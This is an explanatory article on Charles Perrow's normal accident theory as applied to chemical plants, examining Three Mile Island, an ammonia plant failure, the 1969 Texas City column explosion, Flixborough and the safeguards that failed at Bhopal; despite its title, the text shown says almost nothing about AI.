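# Chemical plants and frontier AI in normal accident theory

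## What normal accident theory claims about chemical plants

Normal accident theory tries to explain why some hazardous technologies have accidents that their safety devices cannot stop. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale University, developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station and set it out in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). He attributed such accidents to two properties of the system itself, interactive complexity and tight coupling, and classified chemical plants as having both. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have since used the theory to ask whether the training and use of the most capable AI models also have these properties.

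At about four in the morning on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, stopped, probably because a cup or so of leaked water had set off a false control signal. Emergency pumps started, but closed valves blocked their water, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown the operators the problem. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open. The control panel indicated that the valve had been sent the command to close, and the operators thought it had closed. All four failures fell within the first thirteen seconds, according to *Book Review Normal Accidents*, a chapter-by-chapter summary of Perrow's book for a course at Ohio University. No instrument measured the water level over the core, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three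 Mile Island Accident*, so the operators inferred it from the level in a neighbouring tank, which read high. Following their training, they cut back the emergency cooling water, and over half of the core melted. The small release of radioactivity had no detectable effect on anyone's health. In *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia article summarising the theory, Perrow notes that three of the four failures had happened before and that the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone.

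### Two kinds of accident

Perrow divides a system into parts (a valve), units (a steam generator), subsystems (the secondary cooling circuit) and the plant as a whole. A failure confined to a part or a unit is an incident. If it damages or disrupts a subsystem or the plant, it is an accident. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow a path that the designers anticipated. For example, a cooling pump stops, the vessel it cools overheats, and the operators know why. A system accident, which Perrow also calls a normal accident, involves "the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures", and for some critical period the operators usually cannot work out what is happening.

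"Normal" here means inherent in the system, not frequent. Perrow estimates that system accidents are a small minority of accidents. *Book Review Normal Accidents* gives his figures for US nuclear power, which has about 3,000 event reports a year. Perhaps 10 percent of these describe accidents, and perhaps 5 to 10 percent of those are system accidents. That is 15 to 30 system accidents a year across the industry, nearly all of them minor.

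Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned, unfamiliar or invisible sequences. Tight coupling is a lack of slack, meaning that processes cannot wait, their order is fixed, and a disturbance spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) still used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as near synonyms, and only the book gave each its own list of attributes. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a short commentary on the theory, objects to his wording on logical grounds, because both are standing conditions and a standing condition sets nothing off by itself. Some failure has to start the sequence, and Perrow names six possible sources: design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and the environment.

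These definitions depend heavily on the word "unanticipated", and Three Mile Island shows how hard it is to apply. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve of the same type had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had cut back the cooling water in the same way. That reactor was running at about 9 percent of capacity and was not damaged. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power utility, had also anticipated the sequence and described it in a memo that reached the regulator, the NRC, in November 1977. Perrow replies that such warnings lay among thousands of event reports and that only the accident revealed which ones mattered. This is a fair defence of four operators facing a panel of alarms, but a weaker one of the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, where engineers had urged the company to warn every plant that used the equipment and had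 waited months for an answer. After the accident the manufacturer blamed the operators and treated the stuck valve as an isolated fault, while the NRC attributes the accident to a combination of personnel error, design deficiencies and component failures. People decide afterwards whether to call something a "system accident", often with an interest in the answer, and anyone who sorts chemical accidents by that label faces the same difficulty.

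### How a chemical plant becomes complex

Perrow lists eight attributes of complex systems, each with a linear opposite. His example from chemical plants is a heat exchanger that saves fuel by using the hot stream leaving a reactor to warm the incoming feed. The exchanger serves two parts of the process, so if it clogs, the feed arrives too cold and the product leaves too hot. Operators then see two intermingled sets of symptoms with a single hidden cause. Perrow calls this shared link a common-mode connection; its linear opposite is a dedicated connection, which serves one purpose. The exchanger also links subsystems that could have been separate, and it can create a feedback loop, because a reactor that runs hot warms its own feed and therefore runs hotter still.

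Two units that exchange nothing can still fail together if they are so close that one explosion disables both. Perrow gives an example from shipping. A tanker on the Mississippi scraped a submerged wreck, and the gash happened to open where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, then past a shaft seal into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. Nobody had designed a connection between the cargo and the engines, but their proximity created one. Spreading equipment out removes such paths, and linear systems tend to have the space to do this.

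The rest of the list concerns control and knowledge. Controls in a complex system serve several purposes and interact, so an operator who sends more steam to the bottom of a distillation column changes temperatures, pressures and flows all the way up it. Substitution is hard because a catalyst may tolerate only high-purity feed, and specialised staff cannot readily stand in for one another or recognise trouble in one another's work. Information is indirect because operators cannot see the reaction itself and must infer the reactor's state from temperatures and pressures measured somewhere near it.

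Perrow quotes a plant engineer whose example shows how such an inference goes wrong. The quotation appears in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), a reader's page-numbered extracts from the later edition of the book. The start-up procedure for a reformer, a furnace in which hydrocarbons react with steam, assumed that lowering the fuel gas pressure would lower the temperature of the gas leaving the process. Over part of the range it did not, because fuel in excess of the air supply went unburned into another section of the furnace. An operator who watched only the exit temperature could badly misjudge how far to turn the fuel down. The engineers discovered this only afterwards, which illustrates the last attribute, limited understanding. Perrow says that people who assemble parts can usually see what they are doing, whereas people who run a process that transforms materials often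 know that it works without knowing quite why.

### How it becomes tightly coupled

Perrow lists six attributes of coupling. His own example of the first comes from chemical plants, where reactions are almost instantaneous and operators cannot delay or extend them. The other examples in this table are ordinary features of process plants.

| Tight coupling | Loose coupling | In a chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
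| Processing cannot wait | Delays are possible | A reaction under way does not pause while the operators think |
| The sequence is fixed | The order can change | Purification has to come before a catalyst that impurities would ruin |
| One method reaches the goal | Alternatives exist | Equipment built for one reaction cannot switch to another route |
| Little slack in supplies, equipment and staff | Spare resources are at hand | Without storage between two stages, a stoppage in one starves the next |
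| Buffers and backups have to be designed in | Buffers turn up by luck | Relief valves, scrubbers and emergency tanks |
| Substitutes are few and planned | People find substitutes on the spot | A corrosive liquid needs a spare pump of the right alloy |

The row on buffers matters most in practice. When something goes wrong in a loosely coupled system, people improvise, but in a tightly coupled one they depend largely on what the designers provided, and the designers could provide only for failures they imagined. Perrow allows that some improvisation is still possible in tightly coupled systems. At Three Mile Island the staff used two pumps that no one had designed for cooling a core; one failed quickly and the other ran for days. He also notes that designers of loosely coupled systems count on improvisation and leave out quite obvious safety devices.

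### The chart of industries

Perrow plotted a range of industries and organizations on a chart with these two properties as its axes. A selection of his placements:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail transport | Chemical plants, nuclear plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, the post office | Universities, research firms, welfare agencies |

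A dam is tightly coupled because nobody can isolate the failure of one component from the rest, but its failures are comprehensible. Engineers may be unable to stop the water, but they know what is happening, and Perrow attributes a collapse to the component rather than to the character of the system. An assembly line is neither very complex nor very tightly coupled. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its departments, students and committees affect one another in ways no one planned, which a university even values, but a substitute can take a class, another dean can fill in, and the administration can delay or retract a bad decision. "Complex" in Perrow's sense has little to do with sophisticated technology, and he regards even the manufacture of fighter aircraft as linear.

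Perrow expects system accidents that operators cannot contain only in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity produces interactions that no one understands, and tight coupling leaves operators too little time to work them out.

Positions on this chart are imprecise, because the axes have no units and Perrow placed the entries by judgment. The book treats mining as slightly more complex than linear, for example, while *Accidents, Normal* lists it among the linear systems. The axes are also not fully independent. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that tight coupling itself creates interactive complexity, because a change in one part quickly reaches many others. The dam is a counterexample to any strict version of that claim, but the tendency seems real in a plant that recycles material and shares heat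 between units.

Perrow was more cautious about chemical plants than the chart suggests. He wrote that they are "not extremely high on complexity and coupling". After several firms refused to let him visit a refinery, he got into one by joining a group of Stanford engineering students. He also distinguished how prone a system is to accidents from its catastrophic potential, the harm an accident could do in the worst case. In a passage quoted in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*'s 1985 review of *Normal Accidents*, he wrote that the victims of a chemical accident would normally number in the hundreds, well below his estimates for nuclear power. He published this some months before a gas release from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands.

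### Why analysis cannot cover every interaction

Part of the argument is that a large plant has too many possible combinations of failures for engineers to review one by one. A system of *n* parts contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples. Ten parts make 45 pairs and 120 triples, which an engineer could review in an afternoon. A thousand parts, a modest number for a chemical plant, make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. At one minute each, one person would need about four working years to review the pairs and almost 1,400 to review the triples. The Three Mile Island accident took four failures, and a thousand parts make about 41 billion combinations of four. These figures are too low, because a valve can stick open, stick shut or leak, and the order of failures can matter.

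A larger system is also more likely to have two faults at once. Suppose each part is out of order for one hour in every thousand, independently of the others. In a system of ten parts, the chance that two or more are out of order at a given moment is about 1 in 22,000. With a thousand parts, it is about 26 percent. A large plant therefore runs much of the time with several small faults, and does so safely because nearly all combinations of faults are harmless.

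Perrow insists that linear interactions, the planned and visible kind, far outnumber complex ones in every system, even complex systems. According to *Book Review Normal Accidents*, perhaps 90 percent of interactions are linear instead of 99 percent in systems prone to system accidents, which means ten times as many complex interactions. Perrow's percentages are illustrative rather than measured.

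The count shows that engineers cannot list every combination of failures, but they have other ways to protect a plant. Dulac and colleagues point out that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of sinking, and that an analysis that starts from the hazard can block a whole class of accidents at once. For example, a relief valve on a reactor opens at a set pressure, whichever of the 166 million triples raised it. Perrow's case therefore also needs an argument that the protective devices are themselves subject to unforeseen interactions.

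### Safety devices as a source of interactions

A safety device is another part that can fail and that connects to other parts. *Book Review Normal Accidents* reports Perrow's example of a check valve between two tanks, which is meant to stop liquid from flowing backwards. The first tank normally has the higher pressure, so liquid flows through the valve in the intended direction for years. When the pressure reverses, debris, corrosion or a weakened spring may keep the valve from closing, and if it does close, it may not open again. Meanwhile, the operators believe that backflow is impossible.

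In 1966 a safety device damaged the Fermi reactor near Detroit. Designers had added pieces of zirconium sheet to the reactor because an advisory committee insisted on them for safety, and the pieces did not appear on the blueprints. One tore loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow classes this as a component failure accident, so it is evidence that safety equipment can start an accident, but not that it can cause a system accident.

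Redundancy, the practice of installing two devices where one would do, gives less protection when a single cause can disable both. Suppose a reactor has two temperature sensors, either of which can shut it down, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of being faulty when needed. If the faults are independent, both sensors will be faulty 1 time in 10,000. If 5 percent of the faults instead have a cause that strikes both sensors together, the chance of losing both rises to about 1 in 1,700, nearly six times higher. A third identical sensor would hardly help against the shared cause. This is common-mode failure. Chemical engineers call it common cause failure, and their concern about it did not come from sociologists. A safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE 2018) describes two high-temperature shutdown sensors that the same technician calibrates at the same time by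 the same procedure, so one mistake can disable both. It also describes an airport where a single fire cut two separate power supplies because their cables ran through one tunnel.

Perrow draws on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who concluded that potential common-mode failures result from added complexity, and that the usual remedy was to add more components. Protective devices are also limited because an accident can exceed their capacity and because they cover only the events their designers foresaw.

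Dulac and colleagues accept most of this but reject the conclusion. They argue that redundancy is the only engineering remedy Perrow considers, and that it is among the least effective. Designers can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, decouple stages or remove needless complexity, all without adding parts. This is a sound criticism of Perrow's argument about safeguards, but it undermines his theory less than it first appears to, because he himself names redesign towards simpler interactions and looser coupling as one answer for the most dangerous systems. Both sides agree that another alarm may not help, but they disagree about how far a plant can be redesigned and still be worth running.

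### Central control or local judgment

Tight coupling and complexity also make conflicting demands on the organization that runs the plant. Tight coupling calls for central control, because processes move fast and in a fixed order, only the top of the organization has a view of the whole, and an operator who departs from the prescribed sequence can upset everything downstream. Complexity calls for local control, because an unexpected interaction often starts with a small oddity that only the people beside the equipment notice and understand, and they need the freedom to act on it. Central control is enough for a dam and local judgment is enough for a university, but a chemical plant needs both, if Perrow classified it correctly. He thought it difficult and perhaps impossible for an organization to be centralized and decentralized at once. Managers in the industries he studied mostly erred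 towards centralization. He granted that an immediate response from the centre had advantages, and he saw no clear solution short of a massive redesign that would reduce efficiency.

Perrow has little evidence on how chemical plants handle the conflict between centralized and decentralized control. He found safety engineers debating whether to give operators a larger role as processes grew more complex, and operators who overrode the central automatic system to cut off parts of a plant and shut them down by hand. He admitted that he did not know whether the problem was continuous and expensive in the industry, though he expected that it was.

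## Perrow's accident reports from petrochemical plants

Much of Perrow's evidence about chemical plants comes from accident reports that engineers wrote for other engineers. He looks in them for system accidents. *Accidents, Normal* adds that in the purest case there is no production pressure, and no designer, manager or operator has done anything seriously wrong. The failure of an ammonia plant meets most of these conditions, but the 1974 explosion at Flixborough, in England, is much harder to fit to them.

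### The ammonia plant

An ammonia plant makes hydrogen in a reformer and then combines it with nitrogen. Burners heat the reformer's tubes, and the hot combustion gas then flows into a convection section, where it gives up much of its remaining heat to steam and other streams. The start-up procedure at the plant that failed wrongly assumed that the exit temperature would always fall when the fuel gas pressure fell.

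The operators could not see the mistake from the exit temperature. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the air passing through the furnace can burn 100 units of fuel a minute and the burners receive 120. The furnace burns 100, and the other 20 pass unburned into the convection section. If an operator cuts the supply to 110, the surplus halves, but the furnace still burns 100 and the exit temperature stays the same. The thermometer gives the same reading anywhere between 100 and 120 units, so an operator who relies on it cannot tell a large surplus from none. Perrow calls this the afterburning problem, because the surplus fuel can burn late, beyond the furnace, and heat equipment that the operator is not watching.

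Several other problems contributed, according to the extracts in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999*. Using an auxiliary boiler unexpectedly affected the rest of the system. Perrow counts the fan speed as a design problem, along with the heat from using zinc oxide to remove sulphur. Then a set of louvers, the slats that regulate flow through a duct, stuck. The plant failed catastrophically on December 11. Its owners added some instruments when they rebuilt it, but Perrow remarks that no one can reasonably do much to monitor louvers.

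This is a system accident by Perrow's test. The procedure was wrong, the design had weaknesses, the louvers jammed, and the operators misjudged the fuel. The jammed louvers were an ordinary component failure, but nobody had foreseen that the fuel setting, the boiler and the heat recovery equipment would affect one another while the one temperature the operators were watching barely moved. No one had been plainly careless, since the operators were following a procedure whose error the engineers discovered only later.

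The plant engineer who wrote the report was less sure what to conclude. He blamed a lack of operating experience and an incomplete diagnosis of the machinery, and thought the failure would not have happened if the staff had known beforehand what they knew afterwards. He considered anything above 900°F (about 480°C) too hot, but thought the plant could stay below that even before it had made all the changes he recommended. He strongly recommended one of them, a desuperheater, which cools steam that has become too hot. But he feared that the staff would change and the memory of the accident would fade, and he thought that a system so complex that it needed "superhuman operators" (Perrow's emphasis) to keep it within safe limits ought to be modified.

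Perrow's quotation supports the pessimistic half of this verdict. The temperature limit is a good answer to much of his argument because, like a relief valve, it works whatever combination of faults caused the trouble. Staff who know the limit do not have to understand every interaction, but they do have to keep the temperature below it while starting up a plant whose controls have just misled them. One engineer who heard the paper doubted that they could. Even in older plants, he said, "we struggle to control it", and he did not think anybody was sophisticated enough to operate the plant safely. His remark matters because it is the only testimony here from outside the plant that failed, and it counts against the idea that the trouble arose simply because the plant was new.

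Perrow writes that many production processes probably began as complex and tightly coupled, and became less so as experience exposed their hidden interactions. His example is air traffic control, where better organization and new technology reduced both complexity and coupling. The ammonia plant may have been at an early stage of the same change. If so, its accident was normal for the plant as it stood that December, but not necessarily for ammonia production in general.

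### Texas City, 1969

The explosion of a distillation column on October 23, 1969, fits the same pattern in some ways. The column was part of a Union Carbide unit in Texas City, Texas, that refined butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. (The much deadlier ammonium nitrate explosion in the same port in 1947 was a separate event.) Within a year, engineers Buehler, Freeman and colleagues (1970) published a report on the accident in the trade magazine *Chemical Engineering*.

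The operators had put the column on total reflux, in which it boils liquid at the bottom, condenses the vapour at the top and returns all of it, with no feed coming in and no product going out. This keeps a column warm and ready. A leaking valve at the top made the seemingly safe mode dangerous by letting butadiene slowly escape. A less volatile impurity, vinylacetylene, stayed behind and became more concentrated in the lower part of the column. Vinylacetylene can decompose explosively without air. Meanwhile the liquid level at the bottom fell far enough to uncover the heating tubes, their walls grew hotter, and the concentrated vinylacetylene decomposed.

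The leaking valve and the low liquid level were both minor faults, but nobody foresaw their combined effect. The leak made the contents unstable, and the low level supplied the heat that set them off. This interaction is complex enough for a system accident, but the case for tight coupling is weaker. The column's composition changed slowly, and the operators could have sampled the liquid or shut off the heat at any point before the end. They had no reason to, because they believed the column was idling. The column was tightly coupled in Perrow's sense only in the last moments, after the decomposition had begun.

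Operators can run out of time because a process is fast, or because a slow process gives them no sign that anything is wrong. Perrow's theory tends to treat these as the same problem. Adding slack helps when the process is fast, but only better information helps when operators can't see the problem. At Texas City, that would have meant measuring what was in the column.

### Flixborough, 1974

The Nypro works at Flixborough made caprolactam, a raw material for a type of nylon. In one stage, air oxidized liquid cyclohexane in a row of six reactors at about 155°C and nearly nine times atmospheric pressure. Each reactor stood a little lower than the one before it, so the liquid ran down the line. Cyclohexane boils at 81°C at normal pressure, so if a large opening in the reactors released the pressure, much of the hot liquid would turn to vapour at once.

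On March 27, 1974, staff found a long crack in the fifth reactor. They had earlier sprayed cooling water over the reactor because of a small leak, and nitrates in the water had attacked the steel. The managers decided to remove the reactor and connect the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe. The openings were 28 inches wide, but the widest suitable pipe on the site was 20 inches. Because the sixth reactor stood lower than the fourth, the fitters gave the pipe two bends. They attached each end to a bellows, a flexible corrugated sleeve, and rested the pipe on scaffolding. Nobody calculated the forces on it, and the only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. The post of works engineer was vacant, and no professional mechanical engineer helped plan the job.

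The missing calculation is short. A 28-inch opening has an area of about 0.4 square metres. A pressure of 8.8 bar above atmospheric exerts a force of about 350 kilonewtons on that area, equal to the weight of some 35 tonnes. The forces at the two ends of a straight pipe act along the same line and cancel, but the ends of this pipe were at different heights, so the forces tended to twist it. Bellows offer little resistance to sideways movement, and the manufacturer's literature warned against this arrangement.

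The pipe had been in service for about two months when it burst on the afternoon of Saturday, June 1. Tens of tonnes of cyclohexane escaped, mixed with air and exploded within about a minute. The explosion killed 28 people, including all 18 people in the control room. *Safety and Loss Prevention*, a set of incident summaries from the UK's Institution of Chemical Engineers, lists the event as "Temporary reactor bypass line rupture", with "competence" and "planning" among its keywords.

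Perrow mentions Flixborough in *Accidents, Normal* to show how much a death toll depends on circumstances. The accident happened on a Saturday, when few workers were in the plant and most of the townspeople had gone shopping. He compares it with a vapour cloud that could have destroyed a Florida suburb, but formed at night, when no cars or trucks were around to ignite it. The comparison concerns catastrophic potential and doesn't establish what kind of accident Flixborough was.

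#### The inquiry and its rivals

The official court of inquiry concluded in 1975 that the bypass had failed on its own, at a pressure somewhat higher than any it had previously been under but still below the setting of the plant's safety valves. The court found nothing unacceptable in the original plant. It blamed the disaster wholly on a coincidence of unlikely errors in designing and installing one modification, and thought such a combination very unlikely to recur.

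Other explanations remained possible because the control room was destroyed and its staff were dead. In one, a leak at a loosely bolted joint caught fire, the flame weakened a nearby 8-inch pipe until it split, and a first, smaller explosion brought down the bypass. The court rejected this sequence as too improbable. In a later theory, water could have settled at the bottom of the fourth reactor because its stirrer was not working, and stayed cooler than the liquid above it. When the boundary between them became hot enough, the two liquids would have boiled violently, and the surge would have broken the bypass.

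By the court's account, Flixborough was a component failure accident. The people who built the unengineered pipe made several errors, but they all affected one part, which broke for a reason any qualified engineer could have foreseen. A large escape of hot cyclohexane beside a working plant leads to fire or explosion without any hidden interaction. The accident also doesn't fit Perrow's strict description of a normal accident, because the managers wanted to keep producing and people did something seriously wrong.

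The cooling water supports the other classification. Staff sprayed it to deal with a leak, and its nitrates cracked the steel shell of a reactor. They had to remove the reactor, which is why they needed the pipe. Nobody had planned a link between the water's chemistry and the shell's strength, so this was a complex interaction, and Perrow's list of attributes covers it well. But the plant was shut down for several days between the discovery of the crack and the restart. Nothing was reacting or spreading, so the managers could have waited for a proper design. If tight coupling means that people have no time to think, it was absent when the managers decided not to wait.

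The rival theories make this verdict less clear-cut but do not reverse it. If the 8-inch pipe failed first, a loose joint, a fire and a neighbouring pipe interacted simply because they were close together. If water was the cause, a broken stirrer and a layer of liquid that the operators could not see combined with a weak bypass. Both accounts seem much closer to Perrow's kind of accident than the court's does. But in both, the last thing to fail was still a pipe that nobody had engineered, and a properly designed one might well have survived.

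In 1976 an unattended reactor at Seveso, in Italy, overheated on a weekend, and a safety device worked as intended, venting the contents, including dioxin, over the neighbouring community. Perrow calls this a component failure accident, the result of poor design or of operator or equipment failure, and stresses that plant officials knew about the dioxin. Flixborough was a similar case, and by the same strict standard it was also a component failure accident.

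*Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, an article on the logic of the theory, argues that whether an accident counts as normal always depends on how the analyst defines the system, and that the analyst can usually choose a definition that gives either answer. At Flixborough, only one part failed if the system is the bypass and the two reactors it joined. If the system is the whole company, including its vacant post, its stock of pipe and its cooling water, half a dozen failures interacted. Perrow's division of a plant into parts, units and subsystems favours the narrower definition, but he also counted organizations as systems, so the wider one is not a misreading.

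### What accident reports can establish

One well-documented accident is enough to show that a mechanism exists. The ammonia plant case shows that trained staff can misunderstand their plant even when they follow their procedures, and the Texas City case shows that an idle unit can be dangerous. But several features of accident reports make them poor evidence of how often these mechanisms operate.

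Hindsight is the most familiar problem with accident reports. Perrow complains that investigators can say what the operators should have done only because they know how things turned out. His best example is a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia. Federal safety inspectors declared it very safe shortly before a release of toxic gas in 1985, then came back afterwards, called it an accident waiting to happen and fined the company. Investigators may also prefer to blame the operators because better training is cheaper than changing the plant's design.

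Hindsight can also support Perrow's argument, though he discusses this less. An investigator who knows the outcome can trace any accident back through as many conditions as time allows, and each one looks like a separate failure without which the accident would not have happened. Perrow goes through such "if only" statements for the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker that ran aground off south-west England in 1967: if the captain had slowed down or taken the helm off automatic, if the fishing boats had stayed in port. A long list shows that the investigation was thorough, but it does not establish that the failures interacted in a way nobody could have anticipated, the part of the definition that separates Flixborough from the ammonia plant.

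A deeper problem is that accident reports lack a comparison group. Perrow points out in *Accidents, Normal* that when investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame A and B, and nobody examines the plants that had both conditions and no accident. A third, unnoticed condition may have made the difference. Suppose ten plants in an industry of 1,000 have had a serious accident, and investigators found A and B at all ten. The ten reports would be the same whether 20 or 500 plants in the industry had both conditions. If 20 did, half of them had an accident, and the combination is very dangerous. If 500 did, only 2 percent of them had one.

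Perrow notices this problem in an article about coal miners, which reports that half of those killed had less than a year's experience in the job they were doing. He objects that this figure means nothing unless we know what share of all miners were equally inexperienced. If that share was also half, inexperience made no difference. If it was a fifth, inexperienced miners died at four times the rate of the others, and if it was 70 percent, they died at less than half the rate. The same objection applies to his own chapter. He attributes the ammonia plant's accident to complexity and tight coupling, but every other plant of that design had the same complexity and coupling, and most of them presumably started up without disaster. To show that the two properties raise the risk, he would also need data on plants that lack them, and the comparison would require statistical tests rather than case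 reports.

The evidence from Flixborough has the same gap. Other plants must have run with temporary pipes installed without design calculations, and no one counted the pipes that held. The Flixborough bypass itself held for two months, long enough for the staff to take its survival as evidence that it was sound.

According to *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, the theory assumes that a past record without a normal accident never rules out a future one. That is true of any rare event, but a clean record still limits how frequent the event can be. If a type of plant has run for *N* plant-years without a normal accident, and its yearly chance of one is *p*, the probability of that clean record is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which drops to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*N*. A thousand clean plant-years therefore make a yearly chance above about 3 in 1,000 hard to believe, but they are almost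 no evidence against a chance of 1 in 100,000. A claim that an accident is inevitable, with no rate attached, is compatible with any record. Perrow writes that, leaving pollution aside, petrochemical plants have contributed very little to human suffering as disasters go.

His reports were also an unrepresentative sample. Many of the chemical accidents he describes come from European firms because they discussed their problems more openly. When he attended a joint West German and American conference on chemical plant safety, only one of the invited Americans came, and he used his vacation to do so. Companies and trade associations told Perrow that they did not want to wash their dirty linen in public.

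It is hard to say which way this biases the evidence. A company may be more willing to publish an accident that baffled its best engineers than one in which a supervisor ignored a warning, and engineers at a conference would rather hear about a puzzle than about neglect. Both preferences would make system accidents look more common than they are. But a company that blames an operator and stops investigating may never find out that several faults had interacted. The first bias seems more likely in papers that engineers chose to write, such as the one on the ammonia plant, and the second in reports that a regulator or a court demanded.

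Perrow knew of a better source of reports in aviation. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after a confusing map and a misunderstanding with air traffic control. The investigation found that United Airlines pilots already knew of the hazard because United collected reports of near accidents, which TWA did not. The Air Safety Reporting System, founded the following year, gave pilots and controllers immunity in all but extreme cases and received more than 4,000 reports a year. Perrow considered the reports generally accurate and was struck by how often people admitted their own mistakes. He wanted something similar for nuclear power and shipping. In a chemical plant, such reports would include start-ups in which the temperature misled an operator but nothing broke, the cases his chapter lacks.

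## Bhopal and the dispute over whether it was a normal accident

The release of MIC at Bhopal produced more documentation than any other chemical accident. Union Carbide, the Indian government, trade unions, campaigners and former employees have all published accounts of it. They agree on most of what happened inside the plant, but not on how the accident began. Perrow later decided that Bhopal was not a system accident. It had seemed at first to confirm his theory, since it happened only months after he had placed chemical plants in the most dangerous corner of his chart.

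### The night of December 2–3, 1984

Union Carbide India Limited, 50.9 percent owned by the American Union Carbide Corporation, made pesticides at Bhopal from methyl isocyanate (MIC), a liquid that boils at 39°C and is deadly to breathe. By December 2, 1984, the MIC production unit had been idle for nearly six weeks. Tank E610 still held about 41 tonnes of MIC, 70 percent of its capacity, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), a summary of the company's own investigation. Water entered the tank that evening, and the investigators inferred from the residue that the amount was 450 to 900 kilograms.

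Water reacts with MIC and gives off heat. The last MIC to reach the tank contained 12 to 16 percent chloroform, against a permitted 0.5 percent, because the still that purified it had run too hot. In the investigators' reconstruction, the heat broke down the chloroform, the resulting chloride attacked the steel tank, and the dissolved iron catalysed a second reaction, in which MIC molecules join in threes to form a solid, MIC trimer.

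This second reaction probably supplied most of the heat. Ayres and Rohatgi (1987) calculate in *Bhopal* that 900 kilograms of water would release about 8 gigajoules by reacting with MIC. They estimate that a third of the tank's contents turned into trimer, which would release about 17 gigajoules. The water started the reaction, but the MIC could keep it going by itself, and the temperature eventually passed 200°C.

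At 10:20 p.m. the control room gauge read 0.14 bar above atmospheric pressure. At 11:00, just after the shift changed, it read 0.7 bar. The reading had risen fivefold in forty minutes, but the permitted range ran up to 1.7 bar, and the new operator took it as normal. Nobody knows whether he had heard the earlier figure. At about 11:30 workers felt their eyes sting and began to look for a leak. One of them reported a drip at 11:45, and the supervisor decided to deal with it after the next tea break.

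Sometime between 12:15 and 12:40 (the accounts differ), the operator saw the pressure climbing fast. It passed the top of the scale, 3.8 bar, and the relief valve opened. The tank rumbled, and the concrete over it cracked. For about two hours gas poured from a vent 33 metres above the ground. The vapour is twice as heavy as air, and a light wind carried it over a shantytown built against the plant's fence, and then to a railway station two kilometres away. Many people ran in the same direction as the gas. No employee on duty died, because the staff knew which way the wind was blowing, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Bhopal*, an analysis by a former Union Carbide employee.

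Nobody knows how many people the gas killed. Ayres and Rohatgi put the number at no fewer than 1,750 and probably as many as 2,500, while *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, an engineering handbook, gives close to 2,000 within a short period. The official count stood at 3,928 in 1991. Eckerman and Børsen (2018), in *Corporate and Governmental Responsibilities for Preventing Chemical Disasters*, think it more likely that at least 8,000 died in the first days. They report that police put bodies into a river without registering them, and that hospital assistants were ordered to stop counting. Perrow uses a range of 4,000 to 10,000. Estimates that include later deaths are higher. Höpfl and Matilal, in *Complexity and catastrophe*, repeat Amnesty International's figure of another 15,000 deaths over the following twenty years, though in an account of the disaster that they deliberately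 left uncritical. The figures differ partly because they cover different periods, but much of the difference exists because no one made a proper count at the time.

### The safeguards

The refrigeration system should have kept the MIC near 0°C by pumping it through coolers. At Union Carbide's other MIC plant, in Institute, West Virginia, staff never let it exceed 5°C. At Bhopal, managers had switched the system off, and the tank stood at 15 to 20°C. The company dated the shutdown to June 1984. Kenneth Bloch and Briana Jung, two petrochemical engineers, date it to January 12, 1982, in the Bhopal Medical Appeal's *Learning from Bhopal*. Three days earlier, a circulation pump's seal had shattered, and escaping MIC had sent about 25 workers to hospital. If they are right, the plant ran without cooling for nearly three of the almost five years in which it handled its own MIC. Ayres and Rohatgi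 thought the managers wanted to save electricity, but according to Bloch and Jung and the Journal of Petroleum Technology, they shut the system down for safety because the pump seals leaked.

The loss of cooling mattered because MIC forms trimer up to 200 times faster at 25°C than at 0°C. The reaction in the tank took roughly an hour and a half to run away, and slowing every stage by a factor of 200 would have stretched that to twelve days. The real gain would have been smaller because the water was also heating the tank, but the staff would have had much longer to find the problem. In Perrow's terms, refrigeration gave the tank slack, and switching it off made the system more tightly coupled.

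The temperature alarm was set at 11°C. The tank was always warmer than this, so the alarm would have sounded constantly, and staff disconnected it. The gauge in the control room went up to only 25°C. According to Bloch and Jung, the uncooled tank could reach 40°C, and the operators stopped trusting the gauge because its reading was often off the scale. If the company's range of 15 to 20°C is right, the gauge would have been readable. In either case, Union Carbide's investigators found that staff did not log the temperature.

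The pressure gauge worked, but a change in procedure had made it much less informative. The plant was designed to pump the MIC to the pesticide unit, with the tank kept at no more than 0.14 bar. It had since switched from pumps to nitrogen pressure, which took about 1 bar. A reading of 0.7 bar, which would have been alarming under the original procedure, was now unremarkable. No alarm sounded for high pressure or for a sudden rise. The operators' one clue was that pressure was rising in a tank that staff had tried and failed to pressurise on November 30 and December 1.

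Nobody opened the valve to tank 619, a spare kept for emergencies. Its level gauge showed about 20 percent full, but it held less than one tonne. Opening the valve early would have given the expanding liquid more room, though it is hard to say how much this would have helped once the contents were boiling. Operators could also have added solvent to tank E610 to absorb heat, but that tank was already filled past the procedure's 50 percent limit.

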